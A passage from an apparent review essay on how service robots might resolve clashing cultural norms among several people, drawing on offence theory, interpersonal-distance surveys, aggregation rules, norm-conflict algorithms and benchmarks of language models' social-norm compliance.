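A middle position is to count a norm about how others are treated only when its holder is directly exposed to the act. The guest in the lobby would have some claim because he has to see the handshake, but someone who only heard about it at breakfast would have none.

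In *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*, the philosopher Joel Feinberg (1988) held that preventing shock, disgust or revulsion is always a relevant reason for a legal prohibition, though other reasons can outweigh it. His test for how much such offence should matter resembles the law of nuisance, which deals with things like a neighbour's noise and smells. It weighs the seriousness of the offence against the reasonableness of the conduct. Seriousness depends on how strong and widespread the offence is, how easily people can avoid it, and whether they exposed themselves to it voluntarily. Reasonableness depends on factors including how much the conduct matters to the people involved and whether they could do it elsewhere.

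The test gives sensible answers in all three cases. The robot should shake the woman's hand, because she offered it and would be embarrassed if the robot ignored it, while the guest would be offended for only a few seconds and can look away. The robot should also steady the wife. Her husband would be more seriously offended, since he can't avoid the sight without leaving her, but she may fall without help and can't get that help later. The grandfather may go first unless the girl urgently needs water, because he can't easily avoid his own dinner table and she loses very little by waiting.

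Exposure is an odd deciding factor, though. Suppose the robot waits until the husband has gone to fetch the car, then takes his wife's arm. His norm no longer counts because he sees nothing, yet he would probably be angrier to find out later than to have been there. The act itself troubles him much more than seeing it. Feinberg recognised that nuisance is an inadequate model for such "profound offenses". The robot would be back to policing what people do out of sight if it counted these offenses at full strength, but ignoring them would mean ignoring what the husband cares about most.

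The test can also favour the majority. If offence is more serious when more people feel it, a lobby full of guests who dislike seeing two men greeted as a couple has a stronger case than a single guest would. *Offensive Conduct* (1990), a philosophy dissertation from Rutgers University, criticises this way of measuring seriousness. It defines offensive conduct as treating others without due consideration or respect, rather than causing them distress. By that definition, the robot would offend the two men if it refused to greet them as a couple, but greeting them that way doesn't offend the other guests, however many are distressed by it.

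Giving way may also produce more offence in the long run. Simpson (2018), in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense*, accepts for the sake of argument that offence can restrict a person's liberty, but warns that regulating it can encourage people to become more easily offended. If a hotel robot withdraws its hand whenever a bystander frowns, guests may learn that they can stop it by frowning. Simpson was writing about law, and whether robots would have this effect is an open question.

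Most of these writers were writing about the state, and a change in a robot's manners affects people much less than a criminal law does. An operator can therefore take bystanders' feelings into account more readily, as long as they affect only where or how the robot acts and the person it serves still gets what she wants. Dworkin, for example, would allow rules on where shops may sell pornography if customers don't have to travel further than they would for stereo equipment or second-hand books. But he rules out measures meant to embarrass people, such as forbidding shops to post their goods in plain wrapping. A robot could greet every guest at the quieter end of the desk, which would spare the man in the lobby without disadvantaging the woman. If it led only her there, everyone watching would know that somebody had objected to her.

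## The rules compared on measured distance preferences

Researchers have collected numerical answers from people from several countries on only a few questions, including how close a robot should stand to guests at a desk. A designer can use these distances to test whether different rules would put the robot in different places for the same three people.

*Cultural Differences in how an Engagement-Seeking Robot should Approach a Group* (Joosse and colleagues, 2014) reports an online survey of 181 people in China, the United States and Argentina. Respondents saw pictures of a robot approaching a family of three and rated how appropriate its approach was on a seven-point scale. The pictures showed the robot at six distances, up to 120 cm, and in three positions around the family.

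Respondents most clearly agreed that the robot should stay out of the intimate zone, the space within about 45 cm of a person. The anthropologist Edward Hall associated this zone with lovers and close friends. Positions outside the zone scored 4.61 on average and positions inside it 3.14, with no significant effect of nationality.

Respondents disagreed more about how much further away the robot should stay. Chinese respondents accepted closer approaches than Americans did, and the Argentinians' ratings were more like the Americans'. This doesn't fit Hall's theory, which classed Latin American countries as "contact cultures", where people stand close and touch more, and Asian countries as "noncontact". A robot programmed with his classification would have stayed further from a Chinese family than from an Argentinian one.

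### Three people, one distance

Ratings differed by nationality when the robot approached the woman and child in the picture. Suppose Lucía, Martín and Wei are standing together in a lobby. Lucía and Martín would give each distance the average Argentinian rating, and Wei would give it the average Chinese rating. The example assumes they feel the same about the robot's distance from themselves as about its distance from the family.

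| Rule | Distance | Lucía and Martín | Wei |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority's favourite | 100 cm | 5.220 each | 3.672 |
| Highest average rating | 80 cm | 5.000 each | 4.466 |
| Maximin | 80 cm | 5.000 each | 4.466 |
| Stay as far away as possible | 120 cm | At most 5.220 each | 3.103 |
| Only distances that everyone rates 4 or more | 60 or 80 cm | 4 or more | 4 or more |

Majority rule gives Lucía and Martín their favourite distance and leaves Wei's rating below 4, the midpoint of the scale. If the robot moves in to 80 cm, Lucía's and Martín's ratings each fall by 0.220 points and Wei's rises by 0.794. The average of the three ratings rises from 4.704 to 4.822.

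Maximin chooses the option whose worst-off person fares best. Wei is the worst off at both 80 and 100 cm, and he prefers 80, so maximin favours 80 cm over 100. The highest average favours 80 cm too, but it would favour 100 cm if two more people with Lucía's ratings joined. The four people other than Wei would then lose a total of 0.88 points when the robot moved from 100 to 80 cm, which is more than Wei would gain. Maximin would still choose 80 cm over 100, however many people with Lucía's ratings joined.

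The robot might be able to follow each person's norm from a single spot. If Wei stands in the middle, with Lucía 60 cm to his left and Martín 60 cm to his right, a robot 80 cm in front of Wei is 100 cm from the other two (because 60² + 80² = 100²). But if Wei stands at one end of the row, a robot 80 cm in front of him is 144 cm from the person at the other end. Also, the survey ratings are for a robot's distance from a group, so they may not apply to each member separately.

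A site policy of 80 cm would suit these three, but the hotel would have needed luck to pick it. Asking people what distance they prefer is harder than it looks. Psychologists often measure comfortable distance by having someone walk towards a participant, who says when to stop. A robot could do the same with a family, but the first person to say "stop" would decide for everybody, and Wei could not call the robot closer without overruling that person.

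### Two meanings of restriction

The table contains two versions of the most-restrictive rule, with different results. If a designer assumes that only closeness can offend, the rule keeps the robot as far away as possible, at 120 cm. Wei rates that position 3.103, lower than the 3.672 he gives the majority's choice. He would therefore be worse off under a rule intended to protect people in the minority than under a majority vote.

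The other version follows the formal definition of the rule, under which the robot may do only what everyone's norms permit. If a rating of 4 or more counts as permission, 60 and 80 cm are the only distances that everyone's norms permit. In this version, a robot can also break someone's norm by standing too far away, for example because it seems to be avoiding that person.

The designer still has to decide which rating counts as permission. With a threshold of 3.5, the robot could also stand at 100 cm. With a threshold of 4.5, it could not stand at any distance, because the worst-off person's rating is highest at 80 cm, where it is only 4.466. In general, as the threshold rises, the last distance to pass is the one maximin chooses, and no distance passes once the threshold exceeds the worst-off person's rating there.

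### When the averages agree

When the robot approached the man and woman in the picture, all three national averages peaked at 100 cm, so most of the rules lead to that distance. The majority prefers it because everyone does. It also gives the highest average rating and the best result for the worst-off person, because moving the robot would lower each person's rating. If any distance passes the test of mutual permission, 100 cm does too. Only the rule of staying as far away as possible still puts the robot at 120 cm.

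The same nationalities thus disagree about one approach and agree about another. This is a problem for any program that gives each country a single distance, as the fuzzy-logic framework does. It also means a hotel can't tell from its guests' nationalities alone whether their preferences conflict.

### From averages to people

The calculations assume that Lucía, Martín and Wei each have the average preferences of their country, but ratings varied widely within each country. Only 29 of the 181 respondents were Chinese.

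Suppose ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a figure invented for illustration. The margin of error on an average from 29 people would then be about half a point either way, enough to move the Chinese rating of 100 cm above 4. The example would be even less reliable for individuals. If the robot met two randomly chosen Argentinians and one randomly chosen Chinese person, at least one of them would rate the "permitted" distance of 80 cm below 4 about 65% of the time.

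The respondents were also judging how a robot should approach other people, so their ratings express norms about others, and it is debatable whether such norms should count at all. Someone might think 80 cm is proper for a family in a picture but still step back when a real robot came that close. The respondents did not have to share a robot with the people who disagreed with them.

### Whether a 4 means the same everywhere

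People may also use the scale differently. Some avoid high scores, some choose the middle out of politeness, and some use the whole range. If Chinese respondents tended to give lower scores than Argentinians who felt the same way, Wei would look unhappier than he was. The survey's averages can't separate a difference in feeling from a difference in scoring.

This matters more for some rules than for others.

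| Rule | What it assumes about the ratings | What would change the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority's favourite | Each person puts the distances in the right order | Nothing about how people use the scale |
| Highest average | One point is worth the same to everyone | 100 cm wins if Wei's points are worth less than about 0.55 of Lucía's |
| Maximin | The same score means the same satisfaction | 100 cm beats 80 if Wei's true scores are more than 1.33 points higher |
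| Ratings of 4 or more | The same score means the same satisfaction, and 4 marks the limit | 100 cm becomes acceptable if Wei's true scores are 0.33 points higher |

Majority rule is the least sensitive to scoring errors here, because it uses only the order in which each person ranks the distances. That also means it ignores how much anyone minds, which was the original complaint against it. Maximin is fairly robust in this example, since Wei's scores would have to be wrong by well over a point to change the result. The threshold rule is fragile, because an error of a third of a point would change the result, and a habit of cautious scoring could easily produce that.

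Measuring preferred distances in centimetres avoids part of this problem because the unit is the same for everyone. Being 20 cm too close may still upset one person more than another.

### Distances in 42 countries

*Preferred Interpersonal Distances* (Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues, 2017), a much larger study than the robot survey, measured distances between people. Its 8,943 participants in 42 countries were given a drawing of two figures with a scale from 0 to 220 cm between them. They imagined being one of the figures and marked how close the other could come while they still felt comfortable talking. On average they chose 135.1 cm for a stranger, 91.7 cm for an acquaintance and 31.9 cm for someone close.

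The furthest position in the survey of robot pictures was 120 cm, which is closer than the average distance people chose for a stranger. Yet the Chinese participants' average rating at 120 cm was well below the scale's midpoint. Perhaps a robot approaching a family to talk should come about as close as an acquaintance would. This is only a guess, because the two studies used very different questions and pictures.

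Countries differed significantly in the distances people kept from strangers, acquaintances and close people, but their order was not always the same across the three. Countries whose people kept more distance from strangers also tended to keep more from acquaintances (r = .69), while the link between distances from strangers and close people was weaker (r = .38). With each extra degree in a place's average temperature, people stood about 0.8 cm closer to strangers but 1.3 cm further from people they were close to. Before a robot could copy a country's distances, someone would have to choose whether it should use those for strangers, acquaintances or close people.

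The results also cast doubt on the rules in the fuzzy-logic framework that keep a robot further from people in individualist countries and further from men than from women. Sorokowska and colleagues found no significant link between preferred distance and favouritism towards one's own group, their index of collectivism. Women wanted about 3.7 cm more distance from strangers than men did, whereas the framework's program added 24 cm for men. The study doesn't test the rules directly, because it used a different index from the framework's and its participants imagined people rather than robots. They also stated preferences, which may differ from where they would really stand.

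Argentina is again an exception. According to The Independent's *How personal space boundaries vary in different countries*, Argentinians were the most "touchy-feely" nation in the 42-country data, but in the robot survey they kept the robot about as far away as Americans did. People who stand close to one another may not want a robot to stand as close.

### Robots in place of people

People seem to judge a robot's distance differently from a person's. In an experiment reported in *Making Appearances*, by Joosse, Lohse and colleagues, either a person or a robot came too close to participants, and the researchers recorded reactions such as stepping back, leaning away and looking elsewhere. Participants reacted more strongly to the person. A preliminary analysis had led to a different conclusion, which Joosse and colleagues call premature in the 2021 paper.

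In one earlier experiment, 40% of participants stood closer to a robot than people usually stand to an acquaintance. In another, people familiar with robots stood closer than people new to them, so a hotel guest's preference may change during a week's stay. *SensHRPS* (2025), a study of personal space around humanoid robots, reports from earlier work that people often want more distance from taller or more human-like robots. An operator may therefore have to measure its guests' preferences again when it buys a different robot.

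### Touch across countries

Touch also varies between countries. Sorokowska, Saluja and colleagues (2021), in *Affective Interpersonal Touch in Close Relationships*, asked over 14,000 people in 45 countries whether they had embraced, stroked, kissed or hugged their partner, friends or youngest child in the past week. People used a wider range of these touches in warmer and less conservative countries. Within countries, younger people, women and liberals also used a wider range. The study doesn't show what people would accept from a machine, and hugging a child is very different from being lifted out of a chair. But the differences within countries suggest that a robot that knew only a person's country would lack a good deal of relevant information about that person.

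Sun, Spadaro and colleagues (2026), in *Interpersonal value regulates infection-risky social contact across 61 societies*, asked 42,756 people about contact that could spread infection. They randomly assigned each participant to think of a closest friend, an acquaintance, a stranger or somebody they disliked intensely. Participants then said how comfortable they would be with contact such as sharing a water bottle with that person or sitting so close that their legs touched, and how likely they were to touch the person in greeting.

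Differences between societies explained about 3% of the variation in comfort with contact and 7% in greetings. The relationship between the two people mattered far more, and in every society people were more comfortable with contact the more they valued the other person's welfare (average correlation of .43).

Sun and colleagues suggest that greetings vary more because they are rituals, which also signal status and respect for social norms to observers. If so, people from different cultures should disagree more about whether a robot should offer a handshake than about how comfortable they are with contact. But the percentages probably understate how much country matters in a hotel lobby, where everyone meets the same robot. The researchers deliberately created large differences within each society by asking some people about a best friend and others about an enemy.

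### How much of the variation lies within countries

The best available figure for distance comes from *Childhood maltreatment is linked to larger preferred interpersonal distances* (Haim-Nachum, Sopp and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 2,986 adults from various countries did a reaction-time task in which a stranger or a friend approached. In one of the paper's models, about 26% of the variation that individual traits left unexplained was between countries, and the other 74% was within them.

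With that split, using the correct average for each country instead of one average for the whole world would reduce a robot's typical error in predicting a person's preference by only about 14%. If country explained only 3% of the variation, as in Sun and colleagues' data on comfort with contact, the reduction would be about 2%.

Haim-Nachum and colleagues found that people who had suffered more abuse or neglect as children wanted more distance from both friends and strangers. The effect was small but similar across countries. People with insecure attachment, who tend to fear abandonment or avoid closeness, also kept others further away. A hotel robot won't have this information about a guest and shouldn't try to collect it, but it can still move back when she does.

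*Preferred Interpersonal Distances* doesn't give a comparable split for its 42 countries. The 26% figure comes from a sample in which two-thirds reported some childhood maltreatment, so the true share among a hotel's guests could be higher or lower. Iandolo, López de la Nieta and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural and relational factors in interpersonal distance regulation*, have since tested 305 adults in Spain, Italy and Japan on a screen, and they too treat distance as depending on both relationships and culture.

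If most of the variation lies within countries, Lucía and Martín may well prefer different distances. A robot would then need a rule for choosing its distance even in a lobby full of Argentinians.

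## Whether robots can carry out these rules

To follow any of the five answers, a robot has to perceive who is present and what they are doing, know which norms they hold, and choose what to do when those norms conflict. Much of the research on that choice does not address the first two problems. In this work, researchers give a program a list of norms and study how it should handle the contradictions.

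### Three ways for norms to conflict

*A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) describes a norm by who holds it, what behaviour it covers, when it applies, and whether the behaviour is obligatory, optional or impermissible. Two norms conflict if they cover some of the same behaviour at the same time but give it incompatible labels. The paper divides conflicts into three types according to how the behaviours overlap.

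| Type | How the behaviours overlap | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | They are the same | "Greet the son first" and "Don't greet the son first" |
| Indirect | One is a kind of the other | "Don't touch patients" and "Take an unsteady patient's arm" |
| Intersecting | They share some cases, but neither includes the other | "Don't touch patients" and "Help patients to sit up" |

A robot can often obey both norms in an intersecting conflict. For example, it can help a patient sit up without touching her by raising the head of the bed. If touch is the only way to help her, helping her is a kind of touching and the conflict becomes indirect.

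### Specific, recent or authoritative

Programs commonly settle such conflicts with three priority rules borrowed from law. The robot can follow the more specific norm, the more recent one, or the one from the higher authority. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (Joyce, 2020) illustrates the first rule with an example from the philosopher John Horty. A guest should not eat with her fingers, but if her host serves asparagus, she should. The asparagus norm takes priority because it is more specific. The other two rules can't settle this case because the example doesn't include who made the norms or when.

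The three rules can also give three different answers. Suppose a hospital robot has received these instructions.

| Day | Who gave the instruction | Instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | Hospital management | At every bed, speak to the patient first |
| Tuesday | A nurse | At bed 4, if the eldest son is there, speak to him first |
| Wednesday | The patient's daughter | At bed 4, speak to me first |

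When the robot finds the son and daughter beside their mother at bed 4 on Thursday, the priority rule its designer chose determines whom it speaks to first. It speaks to the son if it follows the most specific instruction, to the daughter if it follows the most recent, and to the mother if it follows the highest authority.

Following the most recent norm makes sense when one person changes her mind, but when people disagree, it favors whoever speaks last. The rule of authority is much like site policy and has the same weakness in a home, where people may disagree about who the authority is.

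Olson and colleagues call the rule of specificity, which says that a specific norm overrides a general one, a red herring. In their system, a ban on a behaviour also bans every more specific version of it, but a duty to do something doesn't require any particular version. A cook who must make dinner but must not cook vegetables can follow both norms by cooking something else, so the norms don't conflict, even though the specific one seems to override the general one. When norms do conflict, the later one overrides the earlier one. If a hospital bans touching patients and later tells the robot to take an unsteady patient's arm, the second instruction creates an exception. If the ban comes second, it cancels the earlier instruction. A hospital that reissued its general ban could therefore remove an exception without meaning to.

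The asparagus example shows a limit of this approach, because its exception concerns the occasion and not the behaviour. If a host states the asparagus exception first and bans fingers afterwards, the calculus applies the ban, though most guests would probably still assume that the exception held.

Olson and colleagues deal with the norms of one person or institution at a time and leave merging different people's norms to future work. Joyce's program can sort a longer list of norms. It represents each norm as a point, draws a line between any two that conflict, and colours the points so that no two joined points share a colour. Norms of the same colour are therefore compatible, and the program compares the colour groups to find the most important norms. It works with any of the three priority rules, so the designer still has to choose one.

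### Putting a price on each norm

Priority rules work less well when the robot can't be sure what will happen next. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) handle this in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* by giving each norm a weight. Their simulated vacuum cleaner has four norms: keep the rooms clean (weight 1), don't talk to people while they are speaking (5), avoid damage to itself (200) and don't let people get hurt (40,000).

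At every time step, the robot can keep or suspend each norm. Suspending a norm adds a penalty equal to its weight, and penalties shrink by 1% for each step into the future. The robot looks for the plan with the lowest expected total penalty, so it can suspend a norm briefly and then follow it again. For example, if a puddle would damage the robot, it waits for the water to evaporate and leaves the floor dirty for three steps. The penalty for this is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701, far less than 200.

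Broken glass is a harder case. A person in the next room has a one-in-eight chance of walking in at each step, so the penalty for ignoring the glass even once is at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001. Vacuuming it up damages the robot, but the penalty for that is only 200, so the robot vacuums if it can't warn the person.

In another version, the robot can warn the person, who is on the phone and has an 80% chance of still talking when the robot arrives. The expected penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. Leaving the glass on the floor for good adds a penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. The total of 103.96 is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call and leaves the glass alone.

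These choices depend on the weights. If a family thought it very rude to interrupt a grandfather and gave that norm a weight above about 126, the robot would damage itself rather than speak to him. The choices also depend on discounting, which makes the penalty for breaking a norm at every step forever only 100 times the penalty for breaking it once. A care-home resident whose norm the robot broke every day might therefore count for surprisingly little. Kasenberg and Scheutz themselves call discounting future wrongs debatable.

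The method also needs much more computation as norms accumulate, because each new norm doubles the number of combinations of norms to keep or suspend. Five people with four different norms each would give the robot 2²⁰ combinations, more than a million, to consider at every step. The method handles uncertainty about events, such as whether a person will still be on the phone, but it assumes that the robot already knows everybody's norms, including exactly how bad it would be to interrupt the call.

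### Letting the norms argue

Another approach compares people's reasons. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) describes an adviser that represents each stakeholder in a machine's behaviour, such as the family that uses it, the manufacturer and the law. If all the stakeholders accept an action, the machine takes it. Otherwise, the adviser builds arguments from their norms and works out which ones can be accepted together.

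In the main example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana where the law forbids it. The stakeholders' norms produce four arguments, and the house adds an observation.

- **The law:** the behaviour is illegal, so the house should alert the police.
- **The parents:** the house should tell them, and once they know, it should not alert the police.
- **The manufacturer:** the house should protect its customers' privacy unless the law requires a report.
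- **The teenager:** smoking for a medical purpose doesn't count as illegal behaviour.
- **The house's observation:** the smoking is recreational.

The observation defeats the teenager's argument. Two consistent positions remain. One contains the law's argument, and the other contains the parents' and the manufacturer's.

The program chooses between them by comparing the values behind each position. Liao and colleagues rank legality first, followed by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, doing good to consumers and health. Under one method of comparison, a position wins if, for every value behind the other position, it has one that ranks at least as high. Nothing ranks above legality, so the law's position wins and the house calls the police. Under another method, the two positions tie. If responsibility ranked just above legality, the parents' position would win under the first method, and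 the house would not call the police.

This design lets the machine explain its decision by naming the arguments it accepted and rejected. But Liao and colleagues assume that somebody has already supplied the ranking of values, which the program needs before it can begin. When people from different cultures disagree, they often disagree about this ranking. The son at the bedside may put a family's duty to protect its mother above her right to hear her own news, while she may put her right first.

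The parents and the teenager in the example family also make opposing claims. A designer who let one spokesman represent each family or culture could leave such disagreements out of the argument.

### Scoring several people's reasons

Most research on adapting robots to people's preferences has dealt with one user at a time. In *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, Civit and colleagues, who also listed the ways a robot could mediate, study how a robot can adapt to several at once. Their robot gives older people physical tests for frailty. If a test goes wrong, the caregiver and the older person may disagree about whether to repeat it.

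The robot treats each reason as an argument with a base score between 0 and 1. Suppose the caregiver gives two reasons for repeating the tests, and the older woman gives one reason against it. Later, the robot sees her lose her balance.

| Argument | Who supplies it | Strength | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The robot sometimes measures badly | Caregiver | 0.5 | For repeating |
| People should get a second chance | Caregiver | 0.5 | For repeating |
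| I'm short of time | Older woman | 0.5 | Against repeating |
| She may fall | Robot, after she loses her balance | 0.6 | Against repeating |

The two options, "repeat" and "don't repeat", also start at 0.5. The robot calculates the strength of each as follows.

1. It adds up the arguments for an option and subtracts the arguments against it. Call the result E.
2. If E is positive, the option's strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × E²/(1 + E²). If E is negative, its strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × E²/(1 + E²).
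3. It chooses the stronger option.

Before the woman loses her balance, E for repeating is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. The strength of "repeat" is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25/1.25 = 0.6. Arguments for "repeat" are arguments against "don't repeat", and vice versa, so "don't repeat" gets 0.4 and the robot plans to repeat the tests.

When she loses her balance, the robot adds the argument that she may fall. That argument also starts at 0.5, but the observation supports it, so the same formula raises it to 0.6. E for repeating drops to 1.0 − 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. "Repeat" falls to 0.495 and "don't repeat" rises to 0.505, so the robot changes its plan.

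The margin is so small that a modest change in the scores reverses the result. If someone gave each of the caregiver's reasons a score of 0.6 because she is the expert, E would be 1.2 − 1.1 = 0.1, and the robot would repeat the tests with a woman who had just lost her balance. Civit and colleagues note that higher scores for caregivers could improve decisions but might also systematically put caregivers' preferences above patients' autonomy.

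The method also counts reasons instead of people. If the woman had said at the start that she felt unwell as well as short of time, the two sides would have tied. Someone who can break an objection into four parts has an advantage over someone who says only that a thing isn't done. This is a serious drawback for cultural norms, which people often follow without a list of reasons. A reason's effect also depends on how the program connects it to the others. In one example with every argument active, reasons that bore directly on the choice shifted an option's strength by 0.11 to 0.15, while reasons that only backed up other reasons shifted it by about 0.01.

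Civit and colleagues developed the arguments with health professionals and older people, but they evaluated the method by calculation, not with users. For disputes in which the caregiver wants to repeat a test, they ran all 262,144 combinations of arguments. The robot refused to repeat the test in 83.2% of them, repeated it in 13.4% and found a tie in the rest. Without the arguments about falling, it refused in 49.5%, repeated the test in 39.2% and found a tie in 11.3%. The method can therefore make a robot cautious about falls, but nobody knows yet whether a caregiver and a patient who disagree would accept its decision.

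### Who sets the weights

All of these methods need someone to supply a ranking or a set of numbers. Kasenberg and Scheutz fix the weights in advance, Liao and colleagues take the order of values as given, and Civit and colleagues let scores reflect either how much a reason matters to a user or how expert the user is. A programmer who chooses between priority rules also makes this kind of decision, but less visibly.

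Suppose a hotel uses argument scores to settle the dispute over its lobby camera. If it scores both guests' reasons at 0.5, they tie, and the robot needs another way to choose. If the guests set their own scores, they can exaggerate, as with weighted votes. If the hotel scores safety at 0.7 and privacy at 0.5, the camera stays on, but the hotel has then set a site policy by choosing those scores.

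People can at least inspect the scores and complain about them, as with any written policy. But a guest who thinks the hotel undervalues privacy will object to the 0.5 score as much as to the camera, so scoring shifts the dispute to the numbers without resolving it.

### Norms that nobody mentions

People rarely give a robot a list of their norms. In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models detect unstated norms. They built 550 simulated scenes covering 11 everyday tasks, such as crossing a road, joining a queue, passing people who are talking, borrowing a shared object and giving priority to an elder. In each scene, the robot could reach its goal by either following or breaking a social norm. The instructions gave the goal but didn't mention the norm.

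GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro planned the robot's actions from a first-person picture. They reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. They broke the norm in about 70% of the trials in which they reached the goal.

| Guidance about the norm | Followed the norm | Followed it and reached the goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24.7% | 20.3% |
| A broad category, such as "traffic rules" | 43.9% | 34.5% |
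| The specific rule | 63.8% | 50.6% |

Without guidance, the models never returned a shared object or washed the dishes they had used, and they stayed out of private rooms in only 0.7% of the relevant trials. Once they had the rule about private rooms, they stayed out in 71.3%.

The main difficulty seems to be noticing what matters in a scene. When the researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a written description of the relevant people, objects and positions, but no rule, its compliance rose from 21.6% to 67.1%, close to the 70.4% it reached with the specific rule. When they gave it five general norms retrieved from a database of 150,000 entries, compliance reached only 24.5%. Nobody checked whether the retrieved norms were relevant, so these results don't cleanly compare noticing details with knowing norms. Still, they suggest that a longer list of customs won't help much if the robot misses details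 such as a grandfather waiting behind his granddaughter.

As guidance became more specific, failures to identify the norm fell from 47.3% of trials to 12.5%, but failures in which the model gave up either the goal or the norm to achieve the other rose from 6.8% to 21.9%. For example, a robot that knows it should not interrupt may still interrupt to deliver a message, or it may wait and never deliver it.

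Each scene in the benchmark has one applicable norm, and the task is to follow it. No scene includes people whose cultural norms clash. Zhao and colleagues warn that the benchmark's norms are not culturally universal. A robot with a perfect score would therefore have learned to give priority to elders, but not what to do if the people present disagree about whether elders should come first.

### House rules and conflicting requests

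*LUDIUS* tests newer models in simulated homes. Its 750 scored episodes form six "editions", each set over one week. One edition focuses on requests that affect several people. Another follows a family celebrating Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year, and gives the robot the family's rules.

| Model | Several people (%) | Family's norms (%) | All six editions (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 77 | 85 | 83.5 |
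| Claude Fable 5.2 | 71 | 87 | 82.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71 | 82 | 80.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | 63 | 87 | 77.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65 | 77 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62 | 78 | 75.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 56 | 72 | 69.3 |

All seven models did worst in the edition with several people, but they are fairly good at following rules they are given. To check that the models weren't just relying on prior knowledge of Korea, the researchers reversed the norms in 11 episodes, for example by telling the robot to serve children before elders. Of the 57 attempts the seven models had passed under the original norms, they also passed 56 under the reversed ones. A family could therefore expect such a robot to follow an unusual custom, once told about it, about as well as a common one.

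In the general household editions, the researchers also measured individual skills, using the best model from each of six companies. The three weakest skills had average pass rates between 63.4% and 67.8%. One was negotiation, which the researchers define as offering terms that each party can decline and revising them after a refusal. The other two were judging what to share with whom and keeping track of what each person knows or believes. A robot needs both of these when it asks people about a conflict, because a careless question can reveal a secret. In one episode, Theo asks the robot to hide a surprise wedding slideshow from his fiancée, Aria. The robot fails if it reveals the slideshow, hints at it or lies to her.

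In the edition with several people, GPT-6 Astra attempted a suitable response in 90% of episodes but passed only 77%, so some of its failures were not due to poor judgment. Extra training also helped least in this edition. Fine-tuning a small open model on social situations raised its overall score from 26.8% to 52.9%, but raised its score with several people only from 20% to 36%.

*LUDIUS* is easier than a real home in some ways. The software identifies each speaker, so the robot doesn't have to recognise voices or faces. The robot sees separate images instead of continuous video, and the residents are computer programs. Every episode begins with a record in which the robot has behaved correctly all week, so it never has to deal with the effects of its own earlier mistakes.

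The benchmark mostly covers disagreement and cultural norms separately. One edition has people who want different things, and another has customs from one family. Neither is designed to test what a robot should do when people's customs conflict, such as when a Korean grandmother expects the first bowl and her son-in-law, raised elsewhere, thinks the children should eat first.

### Norms in conversation

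Robots at hotel desks and airport gates mostly talk, and they increasingly use language models to do so. *Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) studied how often such models break different countries' norms in open-ended written conversation. It distinguished norms between people, which a model should not encourage a user to break, from norms for the model's own conduct. For example, a Canadian norm against discussing someone's wealth or relationships uninvited could apply to a receptionist robot as well as to a person.

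For each norm, the researchers generated 40 prompts, some of which named the country. They then used language models to judge whether the answers broke a relevant norm.

| Model | Norms between people: country not named | Norms between people: country named | Norms for AI: country not named | Norms for AI: country named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 22% | 16% | 23% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
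| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% | 7% | 5% | 6% |

All three models broke norms less often for countries such as the United States, Britain and Sweden than for China or South Korea. If a hotel's robot does the same, it will be more polite to guests from some countries than to guests from others, even if the hotel never intended it. Naming the country clearly helped only Gemini, and only with norms between people. Designers therefore can't assume that telling a robot where a guest comes from will make it behave properly.

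The percentages may be unreliable because no human experts had checked the automatic judges, which may make the same mistakes as the models they judged. The models are also old. Newer ones may break fewer norms, since GPT-4o scored only 24.3% overall on *LUDIUS*, far behind GPT-6 Astra. Cheng and colleagues use countries as a practical stand-in for cultures. Each prompt comes from a single user, so the study can show whether a model knows one guest's norms, but not how it would choose between two guests.

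### Which answers current systems can carry out

Site policy is the easiest of the five to carry out, because the operator supplies the norm and makes the decision. The Seollal results are the best evidence for this, but even there the best models failed in 13 of 100 episodes. A hospital therefore should not leave a rule about touch or diagnosis to a language model alone. It could use ordinary software to lock the robot's arm or block the message. The robot also needs good perception to follow a policy. For example, it must be able to detect that a patient is undressing to obey a rule never to enter at that time.

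A robot can treat each person by their own norm when somebody sets it up for its user, as the CARESSES researchers did. Among strangers, the robot lacks the perception and knowledge it needs to do this, and in a joint conflict it also can't decide what to do.

Majority rule and the most-restrictive rule are both easy to program, because the robot only has to count votes or check for an objection. Finding out what people think is harder. Suppose, for illustration, that two of three guests accept a camera and one objects, and that the robot reads each guest's view correctly 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. A robot following the majority would correctly keep the camera on only about 70% of the time, because one misread guest can change the result.

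A robot following the most restrictive norm turns the camera off whenever it detects an objection. It would do so about 87% of the time when someone objected, but also 49% of the time when nobody did, because it would often detect objections that weren't there. These false detections would increase with more guests. Poor perception therefore makes this rule more restrictive than its supporters intend, while robots that overlook norms altogether, as many did in *NormAct*, would make it less protective.

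Current systems can ask one person a clear question. Handling ambiguous instructions was among the strongest skills in *LUDIUS*, with an average pass rate of about 88%. These systems are less reliable at helping several people reach an agreement.

Better models may fix many of the failures of perception and knowledge, and scores on these tests can show whether they do. The choice between conflicting norms is harder to test, because a test needs a right answer. *LUDIUS* gives each episode one appropriate outcome, such as moving a cup of wine out of a child's reach. No outcome for the lobby camera would satisfy both guests, so whoever writes the test would have to decide which guest should get their way before scoring a robot on that case.
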